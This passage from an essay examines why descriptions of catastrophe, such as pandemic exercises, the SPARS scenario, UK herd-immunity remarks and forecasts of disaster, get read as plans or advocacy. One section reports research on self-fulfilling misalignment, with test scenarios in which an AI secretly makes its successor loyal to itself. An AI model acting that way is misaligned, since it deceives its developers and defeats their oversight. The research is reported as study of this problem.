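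The accusation then changed. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, the exercise gave rise to baseless claims that Bill Gates and other members of a global elite had planned the pandemic. The January statement did not address these claims, since someone who plans an event does not need to predict it. Explicitly denying that they had planned it would hardly have helped the organisers more, because guilty organisers would have denied it too.

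The exercise's openness is better evidence against a plot, because plotters would have had little reason to invite the press and broadcast their rehearsal. Believers can answer that the broadcast was a taunt or a way of preparing the public, but a public exercise doesn't support a theory that would fit a secret one equally well.

The timing is less remarkable than it looks. If some organisation or other held a prominent pandemic exercise every six months, say, a pandemic that began on a random date would have an even chance of starting within three months of the latest exercise. The same reasoning applies to any threat that people rehearse regularly. The choice of virus isn't surprising either, because exercise designers try to pick likely threats, and after SARS a new coronavirus was an obvious candidate for the next pandemic. The more competent the designers are, the more closely some of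 their scenarios will resemble what later happens. Other scenarios don't come true, such as the one Johns Hopkins experts devised in 2001, in which terrorists released smallpox in American shopping malls.

### The SPARS scenario

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had also published an earlier coronavirus story, which made the supposed pattern look stronger. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues wrote *The SPARS Pandemic, 2025-2028* to train health officials who have to talk to the public during an outbreak. *SPARS Scenario*, the Center's 2017 announcement, summarises the plot, in which doctors first identify a new coronavirus in a large American city in 2025, and within three years it reaches every state and more than 40 countries. Gigafact, another fact-checking site, points out that a disclaimer on page 6 calls the scenario hypothetical and the outbreak "naturally occurring".

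In April 2021 the American conspiracy broadcaster InfoWars presented the SPARS document as proof of a plot behind COVID-19, according to *Fictional 'SPARS Pandemic Scenario' Document Is NOT Proof Of A Planned Pandemic* (Thompson, 2021). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) explained in December that the story was fictional and not a prediction. But in January 2024 Instagram users were sharing the document again, this time as proof of a pandemic still to come. One post quoted in Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report on the 2025 SPARS pandemic isn't evidence* described it as an 89-page file "about how they'll push everything".

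That reader correctly noticed that the scenario trains officials to talk about new vaccines and drugs that some of the public will distrust. A person who already distrusts those officials may well object to the training, but officials can rehearse their answers without knowing that an outbreak is coming. The two accusations were also based on the same pages but described different plots, one that had supposedly happened in 2020 and one due in 2025. The second could at least be tested, and 2025 passed without a SPARS pandemic.

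Science Feedback compares such exercises to fire drills. The comparison works because everybody knows what a fire drill is for and nobody profits from the fire. If a landlord held a drill just after doubling the insurance on a building, and the building then burned down, the tenants would reasonably wonder about the insurance, but the drill would prove nothing. Similarly, people find claims about Gates persuasive mostly because they believe he stood to gain, and the exercise is not evidence for or against that belief.

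### Herd immunity in Britain

In March 2020 many people came to believe that the British government planned to let COVID-19 spread. They had much better grounds than those who took the Event 201 exercise for a plan to cause the pandemic.

Herd immunity means that enough people are immune for an epidemic to shrink by itself. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population with no immunity, then once a share *p* of people are immune they infect only *R*(1 − *p*). The epidemic shrinks when this number falls below 1, so the share needed is

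*p* = 1 − 1/*R*

Early estimates put *R* at around 2.5, which implies that an uncontrolled epidemic stops growing once 60% of people have been infected and become immune. This is neutral analysis, but it is also frightening. Sixty per cent of Britain's 67 million people is about 40 million, and if 1% of them died, a common estimate at the time, the toll would be 400,000.

On 13 March Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told BBC radio that the aim was to lower and broaden the peak of the epidemic, not to suppress it completely, and also "to build up some kind of herd immunity" while protecting the most vulnerable. He argued that if a country suppressed the virus very hard, it would bounce back when the restrictions ended, perhaps at a worse time. Listeners who heard herd immunity as a goal didn't have to infer it, because Vallance had presented it as part of the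 aim.

Two days later Matt Hancock, the health secretary, wrote in the *Sunday Telegraph* that herd immunity was a scientific concept, not a goal or a strategy. Other ministers repeated the denial. Sir Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the public inquiry into the pandemic in November 2023 that pursuing herd immunity through natural infection would have been "inconceivable" because so many people would have died. The Independent's *Anti-lockdown proposal in favour of herd immunity ‘flawed at multiple levels’* also reports his complaint that people who had "at best half-understood the issue" had caused considerable confusion.

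The denials and Vallance's remark could both be true if the government was trying to slow the virus and immunity would have been a by-product. But people don't readily excuse harmful by-products. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) by questioning 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a company chairman who is told that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment, only about profit, and starts the programme. The other half read the same story, except that the programme will help the environment. In the first group, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the second group said he had helped it intentionally.

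The chairman had the same attitude in both stories, so people seem readier to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. If people judge governments the same way, many will think a minister who knowingly accepts mass infection wants it, whatever he says his goal is. Knobe's chairman didn't claim to care about the harm, but British ministers said they cared about the deaths, so people might judge them less harshly.

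Later inquiries cast doubt on the denial. In October 2021 a cross-party parliamentary report concluded that the early policy "amounted in practice" to pursuing herd immunity, according to The Independent (2021). The MPs called this the "effective consequence" of the government's approach, which leaves open what ministers intended.

BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported in November 2025 that Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry, had found that government scientists at first advised waiting to introduce restrictions until the virus was nearer its peak, partly to help build up herd immunity. If so, immunity was more than a by-product, because it influenced when the scientists thought the country should act. It was still a means of limiting the harm from an epidemic they thought they couldn't stop. People who heard a goal in Vallance's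 words were therefore largely right, but some went well beyond the evidence by concluding that the advisers were indifferent to the deaths or welcomed them.

Ministers made it harder to separate the advisers' descriptions from the government's decisions by repeatedly saying that they were "following the science". In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett says this gave the false impression that they were acting solely on the advice of SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, and that some experts suffered appalling abuse and threats as a result. A scientist who had estimated how many people would be infected could thus seem to have decided that those people should be infected.

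The dispute continued after the inquiry published its report, in which Hallett described a slow and badly organised government. Dominic Cummings, who had been the prime minister's chief adviser and has his own reputation to defend, accused the inquiry of a cover-up. He said that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing" because the country would reach natural herd immunity by September. From the far left, the World Socialist Web Site (2025) complained that the report failed to explain mass infection as a "murderous policy" that put profits before lives.

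Her report also contained a number that critics could use against the government. Modelling suggested that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. In February 2026 the inquiry's secretary accepted that the report's executive summary had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty in that modelling (Connah, 2026). A reader of the summary could easily have mistaken an estimate of what might have happened for a count of people killed by the government's delay.

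Whitty has said that in March 2020 he told government colleagues that herd immunity was very complicated and asked them not to talk about it. A writer for UnHerd (2023) objected that it is a basic idea in epidemiology and that scientists ought to be able to debate it. Whitty's caution is understandable after Vallance's interview, but it left the public with a frightening phrase, an official denial and few people willing to reconcile the two.

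### "I own nothing"

In 2016 the World Economic Forum published *Welcome to 2030. I own nothing, have no privacy, and life has never been better* (Auken, 2016), about a future without private ownership. Ida Auken, a Danish member of parliament and former environment minister, wrote it in the first person and the present tense, as a resident's description of life in an unnamed city. "I don't own anything," the narrator says. "I don't own a car. I don't own a house." Every product has become a service, and clean energy is free. The narrator also admits to having no privacy, and hopes that nobody will misuse the records of everything the narrator does and thinks.

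At first, readers mostly took Auken's essay as a provocation. *Future Fictions* (2016), published by the technology conference NEXT, called it a challenging set of predictions. *Happiness* (2017), from the digital rights group EDRi, described it as chilling and dystopian, but also reported that Auken had added a note saying it was not her utopia, as some people had thought. *A world without property, privacy, freedom, or problems* (2017), a Patheos blog post, accepted that she was conducting a thought experiment but expressed unease that the Forum had published it.

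Reaction, a British commentary site, traces the slogan "You'll own nothing and you'll be happy" to a 2016 Forum video, a shorter version of the essay. In the essay's title, an imaginary resident talks about their own life, whereas the slogan is addressed to the public, and "you'll" can introduce either a forecast or an order. The slogan also omits the loss of privacy, the clearest sign that something is wrong in the city. The Forum later gave the essay a more reassuring title and said it did not aim to abolish private property.

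Suspicious readers can point to Auken's other work. According to a biography reproduced in Popik's *Welcome to 2030. I own nothing, have no privacy*, she has written for years about the circular economy, in which people share, repair and reuse goods instead of constantly buying new ones. In 2019 the Forum asked its experts to imagine a "better world in 2030". Auken's reply, printed first in Parker's *What if we get things right?* (2019), describes clean air and recovering nature in a place called "CO-topia". This time she was plainly recommending the future she described, and she used much the same device. The Capital Research Center, a conservative American think tank, concedes that the Forum doesn't explicitly advocate a world without ownership, but thinks it reasonable to suspect that people who write about such futures favour them.

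That seems right, since Auken probably does like some of what she described, such as sharing cars, and dislikes the surveillance. But a politician's mixed feelings about an imaginary city are very different from an organisation's plan to take people's houses. Even reprinting the essay can now seem to require a disclaimer. When the TRANSCEND Media Service republished it in 2022, the editor added that they were doing so "without approving or subscribing to the author's or the WEF's views".

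### What makes a scenario look like a plan

The Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum have money and access to governments, so accusing them of starting a pandemic sounds less absurd than accusing a novelist who wrote about one. The organisers of an exercise want people from such organisations to take part because they would have to make decisions in a real pandemic. Leaving them out would arouse less suspicion, but the participants would also learn less.

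Detail also misleads people. Dates, places and a named virus look like inside knowledge, although a scenario needs them to be useful for training. By the test of the burning warehouse, invented details that turn out to be wrong, such as the Brazilian pigs and the 2025 outbreak, are evidence against a plot. People sharing the documents concentrated on the word "coronavirus", which matched. Auken's narrator can mislead readers for a different reason. The narrator speaks contentedly in the present tense, and because of correspondence bias, readers can easily assume that Auken feels the same way.

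SPARS gives the best hint of how much a later event matters. Its text and authors were the same in 2017 as in 2021, when InfoWars took it up, but by then a coronavirus had spread around the world. Still, these cases can't show how much each feature contributes, because people mistook all of them for plans. Measuring that would require comparing them with similar scenarios that nobody suspected.

### Whether the corrections worked

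The claims continued after the corrections. More than three years after the Center's statement on Event 201, PolitiFact was addressing an Instagram post about Catastrophic Contagion, an exercise the Center held in October 2022. The post alleged that Gates and others were planning a second, far deadlier pandemic. Claims about SPARS also returned two years after the correction about it. The corrections did not reach or persuade everyone, but whether they persuaded most of their readers is unknown, because nobody measured those readers' beliefs before and after.

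Auken's note seems to have been better at preventing misreading among people who saw it attached to the essay. EDRi and the Patheos blogger both disliked the future she described but reported that she wasn't proposing it. The slogan reached a much larger audience without the note.

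## Can a description of catastrophe be neutral?

A reader can have ordinary reasons to doubt that an account of catastrophe is neutral. Anyone who describes a disaster has already decided that it deserves attention. Talking about it may make people more willing to accept it, or to settle for a fallback instead of preventing it. A forecast can also change how likely the event is, and AI systems learn from what people write about AI. On this view, an author who publishes despite knowing this has taken a side.

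This argument is about the effects of publishing a report, so someone could accept that every sentence in it is neutral and still object to its release.

### Choosing the topic

Authors mostly choose subjects they think matter, as Herman Kahn did when he chose nuclear war, so an author's choice of topic is good evidence that they care about the outcome. It is poor evidence of which outcome they want, because people who hope for a disaster and people who dread it both have a reason to study it. If an employer chose the topic, it is also poor evidence that the author cares about the outcome at all.

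People also disagree about how much more a listener may infer. Some think speakers may ask their audience to judge a claim apart from its context, which they call decoupling. Others think speakers must answer for any implication they could have foreseen, intended or not.

"Cognitive decoupling" is the psychologist Keith Stanovich's term for the ability to reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real world. Drossbucket's *Cognitive decoupling and banana phones* (2019) gives one of his examples, the argument that roses must be living things because all living things need water and so do roses. Most university students wrongly judge this argument valid, apparently because they know the conclusion is true. Almost nobody makes the same mistake about the argument that mice must be insects because all insects need oxygen and so do mice.

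In 2018 the blogger John Nerst applied the term to public controversies. In a passage quoted by Drossbucket, he wrote that "high-decouplers" think it is enough to say "by X I don't mean Y", and that others should then judge the claim in isolation. He associated this habit with scientists, engineers and analytic philosophers, and the opposite habit with novelists, journalists and politicians, who work with associations and hints. Nerst was describing a rule of debate, whereas Stanovich had described an ability, so someone who solves the rose puzzle easily may still refuse to judge a forecast without asking who made it.

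It can be sensible to refuse to read a description as neutral. *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality* (Brown, 2022) discusses a tweet by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that people could deplore eugenics on moral grounds but that it would work on humans, as it does on cows and roses. After an outcry, a journalist pointed out that calling something possible is different from calling it good. Brown accepts that philosophers need this distinction, since without it anyone who explored an unpleasant idea would risk being denounced.

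But Brown also argues that context is often evidence. People should trust a drug trial less if the drug's manufacturer paid for it. If a member of the Taliban says it is perfectly acceptable for women to stay at home instead of taking paid work, listeners are right to interpret this differently than if a lifelong campaigner for women's rights said it.

Listeners can also be selective about the context they demand. Zack M. Davis, in a reply to the decoupling distinction, imagines two women from rival political coalitions, one popular with green-eyed people and the other with purple-eyed people. Each insists on a disclaimer when somebody cites an unflattering statistic about her own coalition's supporters, but not about the other's. Calling either woman a "contextualiser" would miss that they want the same amount of context in different places. Similarly, a viewer may demand that an analyst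 who predicts his own country's defeat say he doesn't want it, but ask for no disclaimer from one who predicts the enemy's.

### The taboo on adapting to climate change

Political movements have sacred values too, which can make some subjects suspect. For example, Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008) ask in *The boundaries of the thinkable* whether a good environmentalist can support nuclear power or permits to pollute.

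For years, many environmentalists were also wary of adaptation, which means coping with the effects of climate change, for instance by building sea walls. They preferred mitigation, which means reducing climate change itself, mainly by cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) recalled in *Climate change 2007*, a commentary in *Nature*, that policymakers in the 1980s saw adaptation as an important option, but that for much of the next two decades advocates of emissions cuts found the idea troubling. The commentary quotes an earlier comparison of this unease to the religious right's distaste for sex education, which opponents think will only encourage the behaviour it is meant to make safer. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called adaptation a "kind of laziness".

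Green European Journal's *What Adaptation Reveals About Global Climate Governance* describes a further objection, that adaptation was defeatist because it implied that mitigation might fail. This resembles the complaint reading, since people treated an estimate that a policy might fall short as disloyalty to it. Rich countries had another reason to avoid the subject. Lisa Schipper, a social scientist who attended many of the negotiations, recalls in Undark's *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming* (2022) that they worried about their financial liability.

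Pielke and colleagues thought the taboo had done harm, because emissions cuts would take decades to affect the climate noticeably and people were already suffering from floods and storms. Policymakers in the Philippines had begun to worry about the sea rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while groundwater pumping was sinking the land by several centimetres a year or more. The commentary was itself advocacy, since it called for at least as much investment in adaptation as in the international climate treaties. But its example shows how policymakers who think about flooding only as a reason to cut emissions can overlook its main cause.

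Gore later changed his mind. In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) quotes him telling *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention".

### Whether a fallback weakens prevention

Gore's original worry was reasonable, because people sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But hearing about adaptation might also remind them how serious the danger is and make them keener to prevent it. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues tested both possibilities in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), using a news article about an irrigation technology. Some participants read that it would protect farms from drought, others that it would cut emissions or simply improve efficiency.

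In the first experiment, political moderates who read about drought gave climate change higher priority than those who read the other versions, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment showed any sign that discussing adaptation reduces support for mitigation.

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, ran a similar test on 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, protect the soil and store carbon. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops could protect their own farms (adaptation), a second watched one about how they could reduce emissions (mitigation), and a third watched nothing. The researchers then asked the farmers whether they supported a national agreement to cut emissions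 from farming. Support was 75% among those who had seen the adaptation video, 66% among those who had seen the mitigation video and 54% among those who had seen neither.

The adaptation video's effect is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. On a seven-point scale, the farmers who watched it averaged 4.92 afterwards, against 4.47 for those who saw no video, but they had been slightly more favourable beforehand (4.8 against 4.5). Neither video changed what farmers did, since about 16% of each group applied for a cover-crop subsidy that year. Still, learning how to protect their own farms did not make the farmers less willing to cut emissions.

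Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, is a harder test because it could look like a substitute for cutting emissions. Earlier studies disagreed about whether hearing about it weakens support for emissions cuts. In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave Americans balanced information about it, sometimes with a message about cutting emissions, and found no fall in average support for cuts. However, the average could hide people moving in opposite directions, and the finding may not apply to unbalanced messages, such as an advertisement from a company selling the technology.

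These experiments test whether hearing about a fallback changes what individuals think shortly afterwards. Opponents of adaptation also feared what governments and companies would do with the idea over many years. A government could cite its sea walls as a reason to delay emissions cuts even if no voter had changed their mind, and a survey experiment would not detect that. So the claim that discussing a fallback undermines prevention has little experimental support, but the effect on governments and companies is mostly untested.

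### Forecasts that change the outcome

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely when people hear it, and a self-defeating one makes it less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton, who named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, illustrated that kind with a bank run. Suppose a sound bank has 100 depositors with $1,000 each. It keeps $30,000 in cash and has lent out the other $70,000. In a normal week, ten people withdraw their money. Then a newspaper columnist predicts that the bank will fail, and forty people come for their savings. The bank runs out of cash after the thirtieth, so the prediction comes true even though the columnist was wrong about the bank's finances.

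Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that forecasts of disaster usually work the other way, because people who expect a flood or an epidemic prepare for it. Suppose a town has a 40% chance of a serious flood if nobody does anything, and every two percentage points in a published forecast lead residents to do enough work on the embankment to cut the chance by one point. If *f* is the published forecast, the actual chance is

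40% − *f*/2

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a flood |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 27% | 27% |
| 40% | 20% |

Only a forecast of about 27% turns out to be accurate. One reader of Unfolding Atlas commented that an accurate forecast always exists if the response changes smoothly with the forecast. It may not exist if the response changes abruptly, as when a friend tries to disprove a prediction of his race time.

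In this example, a forecast that overstates the risk prevents more flooding than an accurate one. A hydrologist who cares more about the town than about her record has a reason to publish 40% so that residents cut the chance to 20%. So listeners have some reason to suspect that people who warn of disasters exaggerate, even when they plainly dread them. Unfolding Atlas suggests that this incentive may be why climate scientists tend to make more dire predictions in the popular media than in their papers.

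The hydrologist could avoid the problem by making conditional forecasts, such as a 40% chance of a flood if the town does nothing and 20% if it raises the embankment. Both can be accurate whatever the residents decide, and together they show how much raising the embankment would reduce the risk.

A successful warning can look false afterwards. Suppose 100 towns like this one hear the 40% forecast and respond. About 20 will flood and 80 will stay dry. Without the warning, 60 would have stayed dry, so the warning saved about 20, but nobody can tell which. In all 80 dry towns, some residents will remember an expensive embankment and a flood that never came, and may conclude that the hydrologist was wrong or was working for the builders.

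Many forecasts have no effect on what they predict. Predictions about the sun don't change how it burns, and most forecasts about events on earth reach too few people to affect them. When a forecast does have an effect, the direction depends on how people respond. A forecast of defeat could discourage soldiers or persuade the government to buy more shells. Anyone who objects that publishing such a forecast will do harm therefore needs to explain which response they expect and why.

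### AI systems that learn from text about AI

Forecasts about AI may also affect the outcome by becoming part of the text that AI models are trained on. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. If much of the text describes AI systems that deceive people, the model may behave the same way in the role of an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the goals that developers intended.

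Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small language model. The first learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for the third and well for the fourth.

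The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to itself. The added documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

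| Pretraining text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% doesn't indicate a strong inclination to misbehave. But removing the discussion of AI lowered the figure considerably, which supports the idea that such text matters. The comparison can't show whether warnings, technical papers or science fiction made the difference, because the researchers removed all of them together.

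Adding more bad examples had a much weaker effect. About 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of extra text, roughly the length of 40,000 books, raised the figure by only six points, and didn't raise it at all on questions the text didn't cover. One author's scenario is tiny by comparison, though a famous one will prompt many other people to write about it.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further to be safe and helpful assistants. Afterwards, the model that had read the extra bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted. The model that had read good examples kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless,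 it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of carrying out long tasks. The researchers trained each version only once, and their later training was simpler than what large companies use. The experiment is still good evidence that text about AI can influence a model's choices, but weak evidence that writing about AI risks is making today's most capable systems dangerous.

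The experiment is an even weaker argument for staying silent about the risks. Adding examples of good behavior worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of those examples described an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Developers can add such text without asking anyone to stop publishing warnings, though in this experiment it lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average.

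### The cost of leaving scenarios unwritten

Failing to work out bad scenarios has risks too. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that for most dangers, analysts already know what can go wrong. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is. Advanced AI could cause harms that have never happened and that nobody has imagined, so nobody can estimate how likely they are. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem.

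The paper proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance experts separately estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Officials would combine the estimates, publish them and ask for another story. This separates describing an outcome from estimating its probability, so a writer drawn to frightening outcomes would not also decide how worried everyone should be. The procedure could also make people less afraid, since an outcome they vaguely dread may seem unlikely once somebody has to spell out every step and estimate its likelihood and damage.

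American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and specified the wind. Insurers needed the exact location to work out which of their customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. The model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has written it down. Some scenarios could also help an attacker, which is a reason to keep particular details secret. The paper includes one in which a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent. But nobody can prepare specifically for a disaster that no one has imagined, and developers can counteract some of the effect of frightening text on their AI models.

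### Causing and wanting

Suspicious readers are right that authors choose topics they think are important, and that forecasts sometimes change what they predict. Text about AI also affects the models trained on it, at least small ones. It is much less certain that discussing a danger or a fallback makes people accept it. But even if all these claims were true, they would not show that an author wants the catastrophe.

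Suppose two columnists predict that the same bank will fail. One has bet against its shares, and the other has honestly misread its accounts. They publish the same words, depositors queue outside, and the bank closes. The damage is equally likely whichever of them wrote the column, so a depositor judging whether the writer wanted it should consider the bet rather than the damage.

A columnist who published knowing that a bank run might follow is harder to judge. Knobe's experiment with the company chairman suggests that many people would call the harm intentional. Yet the columnist might have hoped there would be no run and thought that depositors had a right to know. If a more careful column would have informed depositors just as well, they could fairly call the columnist reckless, but they would need other evidence that the columnist wanted the bank to fail. Similarly, the charge that warnings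 about AI incite violence could be true of a warning whose author abhors violence.

A viewer who thinks a forecast of defeat will damage morale can say so without accusing the analyst of wanting to lose. The analyst can then answer the objection, perhaps by arguing that the soldiers already know how the war is going, or by agreeing to give the forecast to the government in private.

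## Why people who describe a risk are asked for a solution

An analyst who predicts defeat may persuade viewers that he doesn't want it and that discussing it on television does no harm. Many will then ask what he would do about it, and if he has no answer, some will decide that he is only complaining. Neutral analysis contains no recommendation, so anyone who offers only analysis is open to this criticism.

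Asking for a solution has some basis in psychology, because people respond better to a warning when they know what to do. But a proposed remedy can also make them doubt the danger, and some dangers have no known remedy.

### Problems and suggestions at work

Organisational researchers use "voice" to mean speaking up at work to change something. The term comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1970 that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, object, or stay quietly and hope that things improve. The idea of voice therefore began as an account of what dissatisfied people do. *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice* (Newton, 2018) reports that most researchers turned to employees who suggest improvements only in the 1990s.

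Researchers who study employee voice now distinguish prohibitive voice, which means expressing concern about something that harms or could harm the organisation, from promotive voice, which means proposing a better way of doing things. A nurse who tells a staff meeting that the ward will run out of beds by January is using prohibitive voice. If she proposed sending patients home before noon instead of in the evening, she would be using promotive voice. In both cases she is trying to help the hospital.

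Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017) pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* and found that employees who made more suggestions tended to have higher job performance, while those who raised more problems tended to have lower performance. Since managers commonly rate that performance, Newton concludes that they may regard people who point out problems as worse workers.

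These correlations don't show that managers punish people for raising problems. Staff in a badly run department have more problems to report, and may also get less done. Newton also cites research in which employees who felt committed to their organisation made more suggestions and raised fewer problems. This gives some statistical support to a manager who takes a warning as a sign of disloyalty. But researchers have also counted whistleblowing and protests against unethical practices as prohibitive voice, and people who go that far may well have already lost faith in their employer. A nurse who forecasts a shortage of beds is much less likely to resemble them.

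In *Voice Echoes*, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) reviewed 163 articles on what happens after employees speak up. Listeners generally responded fairly well to suggestions, while the findings on concerns were more mixed. Nieberle and Fladerer think this may be because a concern leaves more room for interpretation, which makes it harder for listeners to see the good intention behind it. That would explain how listeners could come to take a concern as a complaint.

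The evidence for attaching a suggestion to every concern is surprisingly poor. Nieberle and Fladerer cite work by Burris and colleagues in which messages that mixed concerns with suggestions did worse than messages that contained only one or the other, apparently because managers found them harder to process. In an earlier study, Burris found that managers thought employees who challenged existing practice were less loyal and more threatening than employees who spoke in support of it. In typical experiments of this kind, the employee objects to the manager's plan and then proposes a different one, so these employees were judged harshly even though they offered a remedy. However, they were also contradicting their manager directly, which someone who forecasts a shortage of beds need not do.

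Newton surveyed 251 employees of an insurance company and a factory to find out whether it matters how often people raise the same subject. Supervisors tended to listen to employees who kept suggesting the same idea. They were less likely to listen to employees who kept raising the same problem, and less likely to want to promote them. Employees who suggested many different ideas were more likely to win support for them, while those who reported many different problems tended to be ignored.

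People who keep raising the same problem often do so because they lack the authority to fix it. Newton quotes a worker from an earlier study who ran everything in practice but had neither the title nor the authority of the person in charge. The worker raised this several times with a boss who was sympathetic but never did anything about it, even though the solution was obvious and only the boss could carry it out.

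### From threat to action or denial

The standard psychological argument for adding a remedy to a warning comes from the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. The model describes how people respond to a frightening message, such as a hydrologist telling a farmer that her well will run dry within two years.

She first weighs the threat by asking how bad a dry well would be and how likely hers is to run dry. If she has a river on her land, or thinks the hydrologist is talking about farms further up the valley, she has no reason to be afraid and gives the message no more thought.

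If the threat does frighten her, she considers what Witte calls efficacy, which has two parts. The first is whether the remedy would work, in this case whether a deeper well would reach water. The second is whether she can carry it out, meaning whether she can pay for the drilling and find someone to do it.

If she thinks she can deal with the threat, she tries to reduce the danger by having the well drilled. If the threat seems greater than anything she can do about it, she tries to reduce her fear instead. She may stop opening the hydrologist's letters, tell herself that the water has always come back, or decide that he doesn't know his job. That last response looks like the messenger effect, but she is trying to get rid of her fear, whereas the losers in the lottery experiments were trying to make sense of their bad luck.

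An efficacy message is the part of a warning where the speaker tells the audience what can be done and that they can do it. Witte argues that a more frightening warning needs a stronger efficacy message, because fear that people can't act on turns into denial. If Witte is right, publishing a terrifying forecast with no remedy could leave the audience less prepared than before.

However, the speaker does not have to supply the remedy that the listener needs to believe in. The hydrologist may know nothing about drilling, but the farmer needs only the forecast if her brother drills wells for a living.

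### Whether fear alone backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. It measured how far frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward what the messages recommended. The table gives the average effects as *d*.

| Messages | Samples | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
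| All frightening messages | 248 | 0.29 |
| With an efficacy message | 92 | 0.43 |
| Without an efficacy message | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommending something people do once | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommending something people must keep doing | 166 | 0.21 |
| Very frightening compared with moderately frightening | 21 | -0.05 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues' results support the claim that frightening messages work less well without an efficacy statement, but not the stronger claim that they backfire. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the more frightening message would be more persuaded than a random person from the comparison group about 62% of the time when the message included an efficacy statement and about 56% of the time when it didn't, compared with 50% by chance.

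Messages with and without efficacy statements might differ in other ways, but some experiments tested both. In one by Wong and Cappella, frightening messages had an effect of 0.81 with strong efficacy content and almost exactly zero with weak content. In a much smaller one by Self and Rogers, the effect was 0.64 with high efficacy and -0.55 with low efficacy, so fear seemed to backfire there. But in an experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, frightening messages worked about equally well with an efficacy message (0.52) and without one (0.59). Researchers who remember only one of these experiments could easily get the wrong impression of the rest, and earlier reviews had disagreed.

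The comparison between very and moderately frightening messages also matters for Witte's account, in which too much fear can lead people into denial. The extra fear made no difference on average, but with only 21 samples, a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

These results are hard to apply to forecasts of war or pandemics. More than 200 of the 248 samples concerned health, where people can often protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Fear appeals also, by definition, recommend something. Even the messages "without an efficacy message" told people what to do, and left out only the assurance that it would work and that they could manage it. The meta-analysis therefore can't show how audiences respond to someone who describes a catastrophe and recommends nothing.

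Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, explained in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that many of the experiments compared more frightening content with less frightening content, rather than fear with no fear. She also advised against relying on fear alone, and thought that teaching people the skills they need to change would usually work better.

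### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change, like war and pandemics, is a risk that no individual can prevent. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, one of two versions of a news article on global warming. Both began with the same scientific facts, but one ended with the devastation to come and the other with ways new technology might solve the problem. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical that global warming was real, especially if they strongly believed that the world is just. Those who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical.

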